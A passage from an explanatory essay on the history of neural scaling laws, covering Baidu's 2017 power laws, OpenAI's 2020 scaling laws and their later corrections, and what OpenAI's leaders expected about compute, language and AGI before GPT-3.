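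A year later a smaller network gave more direct evidence that prediction can teach a model something about meaning. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next character. The network had one layer of 4,096 units and took a month to train on four graphics chips. They then fed it film reviews and gave its internal numbers to a simple classifier, which learned from labelled examples to tell praise from complaint. The classifier was right 91.8 percent of the time on a standard test, up from a previous best of 90.2 percent. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it matched earlier systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples.

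Nearly all of this information seemed to be in a single unit. On another set of film reviews, that unit alone gave 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent for all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive value, the network generated favourable reviews. The network was trained without sentiment labels, and it probably learned to track sentiment because angry and happy reviewers choose different words.

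The single unit mattered less than the name "sentiment neuron" implies. *Interpretability and feature representations* re-examined the network and found that removing the unit barely hurt a classifier, and that 100 random units did better than that one unit. But if random units also carry sentiment, the network had learned sentiment more thoroughly than the focus on one neuron implied.

The network did poorly on sentences about pictures, which are very different from the product reviews it was trained on. On a large set of reviews of businesses, it was slightly less accurate than a program that counts short phrases, and extra labelled examples hardly helped. Radford and colleagues suggested trying a larger model and a wider mix of text.

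### Would it work at a feasible size?

A perfect predictor of text would have to understand a great deal, but it doesn't follow that anyone can build a good enough one. AIXI, for example, is a perfect agent in theory but can't be computed. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists ways text prediction might have failed just as badly in practice: it might have needed more text than exists or absurdly large networks, or the networks might have kept absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. Even in 2023, Amodei told Patel that if scaling stopped working, he would suspect that common, unimportant words were drowning out the rare ones that matter.

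A model can complete Mary's story correctly by copying a surface pattern, without tracking what Mary believes. The words "her keys in the" occur twice, and "drawer" follows them the first time, so repeating that word gives the right ending. A tester can check for copying by changing the story so that Mary watches Chuck move the keys. The right answer is then "shelf", and copying fails. A model that gets both versions right, across many new stories with different people and objects, has learned something closer to tracking beliefs.

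To test feasibility, researchers can train the same kind of network at several sizes and on several amounts of text, and measure how fast the loss falls. If each small gain took a thousand times more text, the argument from prediction would be correct but impractical. If the loss fell steadily with modest increases in network size and text, researchers could estimate how much of each a much better predictor would need before they built it.

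## What evidence was there before 2020 that bigger models keep improving?

Researchers had been testing how scale affects performance since at least 2001. The early tests varied only the amount of data and used methods far simpler than large neural networks.

### More data

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "principle" and "principal". Well-edited text already contains the right word, so nobody had to label the training examples by hand. Hundreds of billions of words were available online, but most language researchers still compared methods trained on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained on up to a billion words, and their programs were still improving at that size.

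In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. They drew on experience and reported no new measurements. Their essay is also weak evidence for large neural networks, since a reader who followed its advice in 2009 might well have built a very large table of phrase counts instead.

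Sun and colleagues asked the same question about deep learning in 2017. They trained image networks on up to 300 million pictures, more than 200 times as many as in ImageNet, the standard collection. Accuracy kept rising as they added pictures. They described the rise as logarithmic, meaning each tenfold increase in pictures added about the same number of percentage points. That pattern must eventually stop, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

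### Baidu's power laws

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published the broadest test, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which covered translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each, they cut a large dataset into portions, each about twice the size of the last. They trained networks of various sizes on every portion, kept the best network for each portion, and measured its error on examples not used in training. The work took about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many chips.

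In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = a × (amount of data)^−b

The exponent b determines how quickly the error falls. If b is 0.3, ten times more data multiplies the error by 10^−0.3, or about one half, and the next tenfold increase halves it again. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(error) = log(a) − b × log(amount of data)

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. Researchers therefore plot such results on logarithmic axes, where each equal step is a multiplication by ten. If the points lie on a straight line, they can extend it to estimate the error of a system they have not built yet.

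The slopes differed enormously between fields. The last column below follows from the exponents, since halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
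| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

The rows use different measures of error, so the comparison is rough. Still, error clearly fell most slowly in text prediction, and in every row it fell more slowly than theory had predicted. Most theoretical work gave exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean halving the error with four times or twice the data, respectively.

Hestness and colleagues also compared different network designs on the same task. In word prediction, two quite different recurrent designs had nearly the same exponent for how error fell with more data. A better design lowered the error at every dataset size but didn't change the exponent. This suggests that a better design gives a one-time gain, while more data keeps helping. However, they tested only a few designs, and none of their language models was a transformer.

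They did not expect the lines to continue forever. With very little data, a network can only guess, and on ImageNet, networks that saw fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object did no better than chance. With enough data, the error should stop falling, because some examples are mislabelled or unpredictable. None of their four tasks had reached that point.

Most of this work measured the effect of data. Engineers had often improved image networks by making them deeper or wider, but as *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes, nobody had a formula for how much the error would fall. In 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a formula that covered model size and data together, for images and text. They used it to predict the error of large networks from small ones.

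### OpenAI's scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the measurements that bear most closely on GPT-3. They published them in January 2020, four months before it appeared. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a separate power law for each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

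- model size, with an exponent of 0.076
- amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095
- training compute, with an exponent of 0.050

Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent. The trends for model size and compute held over at least six orders of magnitude, compared with two or three in most of the Baidu experiments. The researchers saw no sign of the trends weakening at the upper end, though they wrote that the loss must level off eventually.

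The shape of the network hardly mattered. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer network shaped like GPT-2. As the models grew, their loss also fell on books and Wikipedia, staying above the loss on the web pages they were trained on by a roughly constant amount, which made it harder to dismiss the improvement as a quirk of one dataset.

The scaling law for compute mattered most to anyone deciding whether to train a larger model, because compute is what a laboratory pays for. A company could now estimate a model's loss for a given budget before paying to train it.

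### One curve, two readings

The GPT-3 paper gives a formula of the same kind, with C as training compute in petaflop/s-days:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. The January law from Kaplan and colleagues gives 1.76 for the same compute. The two numbers are only loosely comparable because the two groups of models were tested on different text, but they are close given that the January law was fitted to models less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

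The table extends the GPT-3 formula to larger budgets. The third column converts the loss to per-token perplexity. The costs start from Branwen's estimate of $5 million for GPT-3 and assume that computing gets no cheaper.

| Compute | Loss | Perplexity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 5.7 | $5 million |
| 10 times as much | 1.55 | 4.7 | $50 million |
| 100 times | 1.39 | 4.0 | $500 million |
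| 1,000 times | 1.24 | 3.5 | $5 billion |

An optimist sees steady progress in the fact that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10 percent, whether the model is small or huge. Developers don't need a new idea to get the next 10 percent, and they know roughly how much it will cost.

The same rows also support a more pessimistic reading. A thousand times the compute lowers the loss by only 28 percent, and halving the loss would take almost two million times the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before: 0.18, then 0.16, then 0.15. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that logarithmic axes make this easy to overlook, because they show a tenfold increase as one small step to the right.

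In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) describes the laws as making progress predictable despite diminishing returns. Branwen argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns from scale have always diminished, and that people who use the phrase as a criticism mean that models are doing worse than the known power laws predict. Before 2020 there was good evidence that returns diminished with scale, but almost none that models were falling short of those power laws.

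The formula also has to fail at some point, because it would eventually predict a loss below the entropy of the text, the lower limit that Shannon tried to measure. The figure of 1.24 may therefore be too low, though in January 2020 nobody knew how far away that limit was.

### Lower loss and new abilities

Whether a 28 percent reduction is worth $5 billion depends on what the model can do afterwards, which the curves did not show. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* notes that lower loss does not necessarily mean better performance.

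In January 2020, a researcher with the new scaling law and a pocket calculator could have forecast a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3, but not its ability to do arithmetic. Sums are too rare in text to visibly affect the average loss. Testing existing models would also have been misleading, because they could hardly add.

Loss can fall smoothly while other measures change suddenly. For example, someone who had tested only the Baidu image networks trained on the smallest portions of data would have found no improvement in accuracy and might have concluded that more data was useless.

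The measurements were strong evidence that gains from scale would be regular, which is one of the five claims in the forecast. They were much weaker evidence that a text predictor would lead toward AGI, and a straight-line trend gave anyone who already doubted this no reason to change their mind.

### The corrections

Later researchers found mistakes in the scaling laws, mostly about how to allocate compute. Training compute grows with both parameters and tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Their exponents imply that with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

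In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute, with around 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same compute, it beat DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. By the new rule, its compute would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

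*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), an unsigned article on the dispute, summarizes two 2024 attempts to explain it. In one, Pearce and Song traced much of the disagreement to how OpenAI counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the count because the curves then looked cleaner. In one of their small networks, with two layers 128 units wide, embedding parameters outnumber the others by about 16 to 1, while in their GPT-2-sized network they add only about 5 percent. Leaving them out therefore made small models look much smaller than they were, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

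Porian and colleagues found a similar omission in the compute count, and two problems with training. OpenAI had not adjusted certain training settings for each model size. It had also given small models too long a warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) rises from zero. The warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By the 20-to-1 rule, the ideal training run for a model with 7 million parameters is only about 140 million tokens, less than a tenth as long.

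Hoffmann and colleagues had also made a mistake in one of their three estimates of the best balance, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 by reconstructing the data. A fitting program adjusts a formula step by step until the improvements become too small to matter. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all their data points instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look tiny, so the program stopped too early. They acknowledged the mistake. The corrected fit agreed better with their other two methods, which strengthened the 20-to-1 rule.

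The harshest criticism came in July 2026 from Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI when the first scaling laws were published. His blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, opens by claiming that a bug made the original law wrong. Wallstreetcn's sensational Chinese report on the post, *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, explains his reasoning. OpenAI had trained its models for a fixed 250,000 steps, about 130 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate smoothly to zero over the run. Progress slows as the rate approaches zero, so the loss levels off even if the model could have learned more. The researchers could easily have mistaken this leveling off for a sign that more data would not help.

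Almeida was right that the law was a poor guide, but he probably blamed the wrong part of the learning-rate schedule. Porian and colleagues reproduced the DeepMind result with a learning rate that never fell. Changing how the rate fell made little difference, but the warm-up did matter. Almeida admitted that he had missed the problem at the time and asked for a corrective note on the original paper.

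None of these errors undermines the central claim that loss falls predictably with scale. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, distinguishes that observation from its main use, deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. The corrections changed that division and, if anything, made scaling look better, because Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute.

The best later test was GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. The prediction was highly accurate. Unlike the 2020 version, the formula included a constant for the loss that no model can remove.

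Developers have since moved away from the 20-to-1 rule too, for a different reason. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* explains that a small model costs less to run, and once enough people use it, the savings exceed the cost of the extra training.

### Why Baidu made no comparable bet

Two and a half years before GPT-3, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed that text prediction improved regularly with scale. They wrote that their results underscored the importance of continuing to scale up computation. Their paper suggests several reasons why OpenAI, rather than Baidu, built GPT-3, although it cannot show what Baidu's managers were thinking.

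Of the four areas, text appeared to benefit least from more data. Ten times more data could halve speech recognition errors but would barely reduce the loss in predicting words. The researchers concluded that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. They also wrote that the potential gains were immense if someone could make the loss fall faster as data increased. Looking for a better method was a natural response to such slow improvement.

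The researchers also faced practical obstacles. Their largest models often ran out of GPU memory, and their longest training runs took six weeks. They knew they could split a model across several chips, but this required substantial changes to their software. The transformer was also only six months old at the time.

Perhaps the most important reason is that they had little cause to think a lower loss would be so valuable. They described language models as useful components of speech recognition and translation systems, where a loss a few percent lower means slightly fewer wrong words, and nobody would spend millions of dollars on that. The idea that removing the last fraction of a bit of loss might require reasoning was already in print, but in 2017 the evidence from neural networks was little more than one network that could tell good reviews from bad ones.

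Researchers took the idea to other labs. Dario Amodei had seen similar gains in speech recognition while working at Baidu, before he joined OpenAI. Heewoo Jun, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, was writing about scaling laws with Kaplan by the end of 2020.

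## What did OpenAI's leaders expect, and when?

Outsiders have an unusually good record of what OpenAI's leaders expected because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded the laboratory in December 2015 as a nonprofit to try to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Musk resigned in February 2018 and later sued over its turn toward profit. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing private emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and more emails became public in court. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

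The emails about research date from well before GPT-3, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish and blacked out some passages. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journals. The senders of the research emails had a reason to sound confident, because most of the emails went to Musk, a major donor, and some included requests for more money.

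### Why Sutskever changed his mind about compute

In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised how long AI researchers were taking to figure out concepts, a problem that did not sound "super hard" to him. Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet as a student and now led OpenAI's research, disagreed the same morning. He said machines would also have to learn without labels, use what they learned on one task for another, and keep learning over a lifetime, and that the field was "doing pretty badly with language". "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas," he wrote. He thought computers might also be too slow, but said nobody could tell. Massive clusters were worth getting, in his view, "but they play a less important role" than talented people.

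He did think hardware would matter a great deal once somebody had the ideas. Seven weeks earlier, in an email in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, he had discussed a scenario in which someone with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" builds a dangerous AI from openly published research.

By June 2017 he had reversed the order. He told Musk that 95 percent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly, and he attributed this to an advance in engineering. A large cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments at the same time but could not make a single big one finish sooner, so a university group could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of GPUs, which let them run an experiment a hundred times bigger than a single machine could handle in about the same time. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had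 therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

OpenAI was seeing this in its work on Dota 2, a video game played between two teams of five. Its experiments on a simplified one-on-one version already used more than a thousand processor cores, with very small networks, and the program played better when OpenAI added machines. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) recalled realizing in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute, and trying to calculate how much. The founders wrote this account seven years later, during the legal fight, but the June email is consistent with it.

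The same update called self-play "a key path to AGI". The rules of a game can be simple while the best way to play it is very complicated. An agent that plays copies of itself always faces an opponent of its own level, so it has to keep getting better to win. Sutskever described this as getting "something out of nothing". Language came up only as something simulated agents might invent to communicate with each other. Sutskever did not mention the sentiment neuron, which he had published with Radford and Jozefowicz two months before.

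### The predictions of July 2017

On 12 July Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer argument. Neural networks had been the right idea from the start, he wrote, and slow computers might explain every past failure to build AGI. He compared AI with particle physics, where even brilliant people learn little if their accelerator is too small. Breakthroughs had consistently come from networks that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose the thread if they have to wait longer. Hardware therefore determined which breakthroughs were possible at any given time. (The rule was a loose one, since his own sentiment network had trained for a month.)

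He still thought several key ideas were missing. Nobody knew how to teach a system to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems, with each skill building on the last, or how to make one curious or able to apply familiar concepts in an unfamiliar situation. But he expected researchers to find the algorithms if they had enough hardware, the same argument Moravec had made to his critics in 1998. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible.

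The email, which OpenAI published almost in full, also contains predictions that are specific enough to score.

| Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples | August 2017 | Wrong |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong |
| AI proves a long-standing open theorem | July 2020 | Wrong |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Wrong |
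| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Partly right |
| Deep learning hardware gets 10 times faster each year | 2021 or 2022 | Wrong |
| One night's computing is enough for AGI, given the right algorithm | 2021 at the earliest | Impossible to score |
| Researchers find that algorithm in a competitive multi-agent simulation | 2023 to 2025 at the earliest | Wrong about the method |
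| AGI takes less than $10 billion of hardware | None | Open |

Adversarial examples are inputs, such as slightly altered pictures, that fool a network while looking normal to people. Sutskever gave OpenAI seven weeks to solve the problem, and researchers are still working on it.

In his June update, he had promised that within six months a robot hand would do at least one of three tricks: solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen, or roll a pair of Chinese exercise balls. Eighteen months later, Altman told Musk that OpenAI planned to show all three in early 2019. The hand solved a cube in October 2019, though it usually failed on the hardest scrambles. Robotics was still far from solved in 2020.

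The theorem prediction is slightly harder to judge. In 2019 mathematicians used a computer to settle the last open dimension of Keller's conjecture, a 1930 question about filling space with cubes. But they had reduced the problem to a finite search that conventional software could run, so it's hard to count this as AI in Sutskever's sense. In programming contests, DeepMind's AlphaCode reached roughly the level of an average competitor in 2022. AI systems have since met both predictions, years after the deadline.

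The chatbot prediction came closest. In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot that could hold a fairly sensible conversation but that the public could not use. A month later, in Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, Altman still described "dialogue that actually makes sense" as something to come. ChatGPT, which many people found convincing, appeared more than two years after the deadline.

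The hardware prediction was the least accurate. A tenfold speedup every year would have made chips 100,000 times faster after five years, but Nvidia's leading chip for training networks was about two and a half times as fast in 2020 as in 2017, and about eight times as fast in 2022. Laboratories made up some of the difference by buying more chips and training for longer.

Sutskever's dates for AGI are hard to call wrong, because he wrote "in as little as four years" and made success depend on having the right algorithm. He was more definite about where that algorithm would come from, and he was wrong about that. By 2023 the most capable general systems were language models with further training.

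Altman now wants 250 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2033, which he estimates would cost around $10 trillion, the journalist Karen Hao told Scientific American in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. That is a thousand times the $10 billion figure, but much of this capacity would serve users, so it doesn't show what building the first AGI would cost.

Sutskever's prediction about Dota, the game his own laboratory was working on, was much more accurate. In June he said OpenAI would solve the one-against-one version within a month, and in August its program beat the world's best players. Someone who had just watched a system improve that quickly could easily expect equally fast progress in other areas.

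Brockman held the same view in January 2018. He wrote to Musk that OpenAI had "a credible path" to AGI through self-play among competing agents, an approach that Dota and DeepMind's AlphaGo had validated. He said he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years. He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years.

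In his email, sent five months before OpenAI published GPT-1, chief technology officer Greg Brockman ranked the field's most important achievements of the previous five years. He put two game-playing systems at the top, followed by eight other breakthroughs, including two translation systems, several image generators and a speech generator. He did not list predicting text, the transformer or the sentiment neuron.

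### "A serious possibility"

Sutskever made the case in public in November 2018, in a keynote at the AI Frontiers Conference. OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress, he said, and had concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". Synced's *OpenAI Founder* lists the evidence he presented:

- Image recognition error on ImageNet had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.1 percent in 2016.
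- The best score for English-to-French translation had risen from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations.
- Networks could generate realistic pictures.
- Programs had beaten professionals at Go and Dota 2.

He attributed much of this to compute, which had grown 300,000-fold in six years for the largest training runs. Although GPT-1 had come out five months earlier, translation was the only language task on the list, and translation systems learn from pairs of matching sentences.

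Sutskever argued that deep learning had repeatedly overcome barriers that people thought insurmountable, so nobody should be confident that the next one would hold. This is a reasonable case against ruling AGI out. It is much less useful for deciding how to build AGI, because the successes came from very different kinds of training, and he acknowledged that reasoning, abstraction and learning without labels remained unsolved.

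A month later Altman sent Musk a progress report, also among the emails OpenAI published. It covered Dota first, then robot hands, then "fast progress on language". Altman hoped that within a year OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot. OpenAI has blacked out the next passage. In the sentence after it, Altman hopes that "this unsupervised learning", meaning learning without labels, will lead to models that never misclassify an image a person would get right. The hidden lines probably contain more about language models, so Altman may have expected more from these models than the visible text shows. GPT-2 came out two months after the email.

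OpenAI's leaders gave language more weight after GPT-2, but they did not conclude that it would be enough for AGI. In *Episode 85* of Voices in AI, recorded soon after GPT-2's release in 2019, Sutskever said that learning without labels was showing "signs of life" and that AGI would make heavy use of it. He thought deep learning would probably stay in use until AGI arrived, but he also said that "important missing pieces exist" and that nobody knew whether AGI would take years or decades.

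Brockman said more specifically that spring that OpenAI was going to make GPT-2 ten, a hundred and a thousand times bigger, and that it did not know what the result would be. He thought size alone was unlikely to produce full reasoning, because a language model uses the same amount of computation for every word, while a person can think longer about a hard question. He suggested that a model could perhaps write out a series of thoughts and keep only the end. Developers now train models to reason in much this way, so his doubt about pure text prediction was one of the better forecasts made at OpenAI.

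### Amodei's path

Dario Amodei first noticed the effects of scale while building a speech recognition product at Baidu. He had come to AI from another field and joined Andrew Ng's group there, which gave him plenty of data and GPUs and asked him to build the best system he could. He told Patel in 2023 that he tried the simplest things he could think of, such as more layers, longer training and more data, and saw very consistent patterns. Adding layers is not the kind of clever, new idea that a young academic needs. Amodei called his discovery beginner's luck, and at first assumed that the pattern held only for speech.

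Shortly before OpenAI began, Amodei met Sutskever, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that what he had seen in speech was general. A network would improve if researchers gave it good data and enough room, and avoided numerical mistakes. He remembers seeing the same pattern in Dota and in robotics over the next two years. He thought progress in robotics was slow, which others treated as a counterexample, because robots had too little data, and that performance improved in the usual way within the data available.

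Sutskever's email to Musk of February 2016 is much better evidence than this remark of how he weighed compute at the time. In the email, sent only a few months after the remark, he said that clusters mattered less than ideas. He could have believed both that networks learn readily and that the field lacked key ideas without contradicting himself.

Amodei wrote up his own view in an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It held that clever new methods matter little and that progress depends on a few things, of which he thinks he listed seven:

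1. the amount of compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. a training goal that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or earning rewards
6. and 7. two technical conditions, to do with normalization and conditioning, that keep the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking out of control

Amodei dates the memo to 2017, but he also says that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have meant an internal version, since he also recalls Radford working on GPT-1 in 2017, or he may be off by a year. The date matters because nearly all the evidence from language models came after early 2017, and by the summer of 2018 a pretrained transformer had already done well on a range of language tasks.

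Outsiders know the memo only from Amodei's account, so they cannot check it against the original. His version closely matches the practice of 2026, which combines text prediction with reinforcement learning. He could have had both in mind then, because by mid-2017 he had already worked on training systems with rewards based on human judgements, but people also tend to remember such details as closer to later developments than they were.

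As Amodei remembers it, the memo did not single out text. He told Patel that it "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular" and that language was one area among many, alongside robotics and games. He recalls giving scaling only about even odds in 2019. After GPT-3, he thought that language models might already have learned most of what they could from language, and that adding reinforcement learning might be a better use of compute than making them bigger. Larger models kept improving, and he told Patel that this was an area where he "was not prescient".

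### Radford's project

Alec Radford, who led the sentiment neuron work and then GPT-1, did more than anyone else at OpenAI to make text prediction a serious option. The emails of 2017 and early 2018 show that it was a small part of the laboratory's plans. Brockman said in 2019 that one person there had pushed on language for a long time. He said that a few people at OpenAI would try an idea at small scale and, if it showed promise, the laboratory would add people and computers until the team had ten or fifteen people, as it did for Dota and robotics. OpenAI expanded its language work because of GPT-1's results.

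This approach suited a laboratory whose leaders were unsure what would work. Sutskever could believe in self-play and still co-author Radford's paper, and the language project needed few resources until it had results. It also means that OpenAI's eventual success with text is weak evidence that its leaders expected it.

GPT-1 impressed Amodei because the same model could learn many tasks with a little fine-tuning. He told Patel that getting the language model right was "sort of halfway to everywhere".

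Musk seems to have been much less impressed by an early language system. In May 2026 Brockman testified that Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told the researchers building it that "kids on the internet could do a better job of it". Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) does not identify the system or give a date. If Musk was still at OpenAI, he said this before GPT-1 came out, and he may well have been right about the quality of the output at the time. Brockman was also recalling the remarks many years later, on one side of a lawsuit, and the verdict does not settle whether his account is accurate.

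### The money

OpenAI's leaders acted on their belief in compute even though it meant giving up a purely nonprofit structure. In January 2018 Brockman had called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and written that, to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. In March 2019 the company announced a for-profit arm that capped what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk history with ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (2022). In September 2016, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

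OpenAI announced its new structure a month after GPT-2, but the emails suggest that the reason for the change predates that model. In July 2017 Brockman had already written that OpenAI should become a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018. Musk agreed that the structure had to change, but the founders could not agree on how much control he would have. At the time they expected AGI to come from self-play, a belief they formed largely by watching a program play Dota. That belief helped OpenAI get the Microsoft cluster on which it later trained the language model GPT-3.

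Musk believed in compute at least as strongly. In December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He put its chance of remaining relevant next to Google at zero unless something changed dramatically. He was right that costs would rise, but spending a few million dollars on training GPT-3 was enough to put OpenAI ahead.

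Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* appeared in 2025, calls the pursuit of AGI "a faith-based idea". She told Scientific American that she finds it hard to tell whether Altman is a believer or has found such beliefs politically useful. The July 2017 email partly supports her description. Sutskever had a real argument about hardware, but his dates went far beyond what it supported, and he gave them in a message about how much money OpenAI needed. Her description fits the scaling laws of January 2020 less well, because they were based on measurements that could have come out differently, though these measured loss rather than progress toward AGI.

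### What they believed before GPT-3

In February 2020, three months before GPT-3, Altman told Rescale's conference that compute mattered more than data. His main example was still Dota, where the agents had needed no human data. He expected the largest models to keep growing about eightfold a year for another five years. He said most people expect a steeply rising curve to flatten after a few months, but his own default was to assume it would continue for a while.

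Altman was also enthusiastic about language. He told Rescale it would be "the first way that people really feel powerful AI", which was a good prediction about products. He was more cautious about AGI, and thought it "probable" that the field was missing some big ideas.

The table sets out what the documents show for each of the five claims.

| Date | Compute | Networks | Regular gains | Text | General AI |
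|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Less important than ideas | Key ideas missing | Not mentioned | A weak spot | The goal, with no date |
| July 2017 | Decisive | Right all along, with some ideas missing | Seen in Dota | Chatbots, but no special role in AGI | Possible from about 2023 |
| Late 2018 | Decisive | Yes | Inferred from past progress | One project among several | A serious near-term possibility |
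| Spring 2019 | Decisive | Likely to last until AGI | Expected as GPT-2 grows | Important, but reasoning needs more | Years or decades away |
| February 2020 | Decisive | Yes, with big ideas probably missing | Measured in language models | The next big application | Expected, with no date |

The claim about text came last, and none of these statements presents text prediction as the central route to AGI. Hao's reporting from the same month comes closest to doing so. After nearly three dozen interviews, she wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that OpenAI's teams were pursuing competing approaches. The language team thought a system could learn a great deal about the world from text alone, while the robotics team thought intelligence needed a body. She also described a secret new project to train one system on images, text and other data with enormous computing power. People who knew of the plan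 told her that OpenAI's leaders considered it the most promising way to reach AGI.

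## What did the 2018 study of training compute show, and did its trend hold?

The 300,000-fold rise that Sutskever cited in his 2018 talk came from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, a blog post that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in May 2018. Moravec and Legg had worked from the price and speed of computers, whereas Amodei and Hernandez estimated how much computing researchers had used in their largest training runs. They found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

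### How OpenAI counted

Amodei and Hernandez picked fifteen results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate. Where a paper described its network fully, they counted the operations directly. For AlexNet, the sum is

1.2 million images × 90 passes through them × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

The last two factors also give the six operations per parameter for GPT-3. Where a paper gave less detail, the study multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and a guess at the fraction of that speed the researchers achieved, usually a third. Both methods give estimates for AlexNet between 0.005 and 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

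Some of the other estimates were much rougher. Google's finished translation system had needed somewhere between 10 and 100 times as much compute as a smaller experiment, so the study multiplied the experiment's figure by about 30. But the trend is so steep that even a threefold error moves a point by only about five months.

The headline figures agree with each other. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by self-play, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, a little over 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is 18.2 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take 62 months. AlexNet appeared in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, 61 months later. If compute had followed Moore's law, the long-standing pace at which chips improve, it would have grown only about sevenfold. (The post first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for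 headline AI results* (2018) recorded the next day, and some of the replies use that number.)

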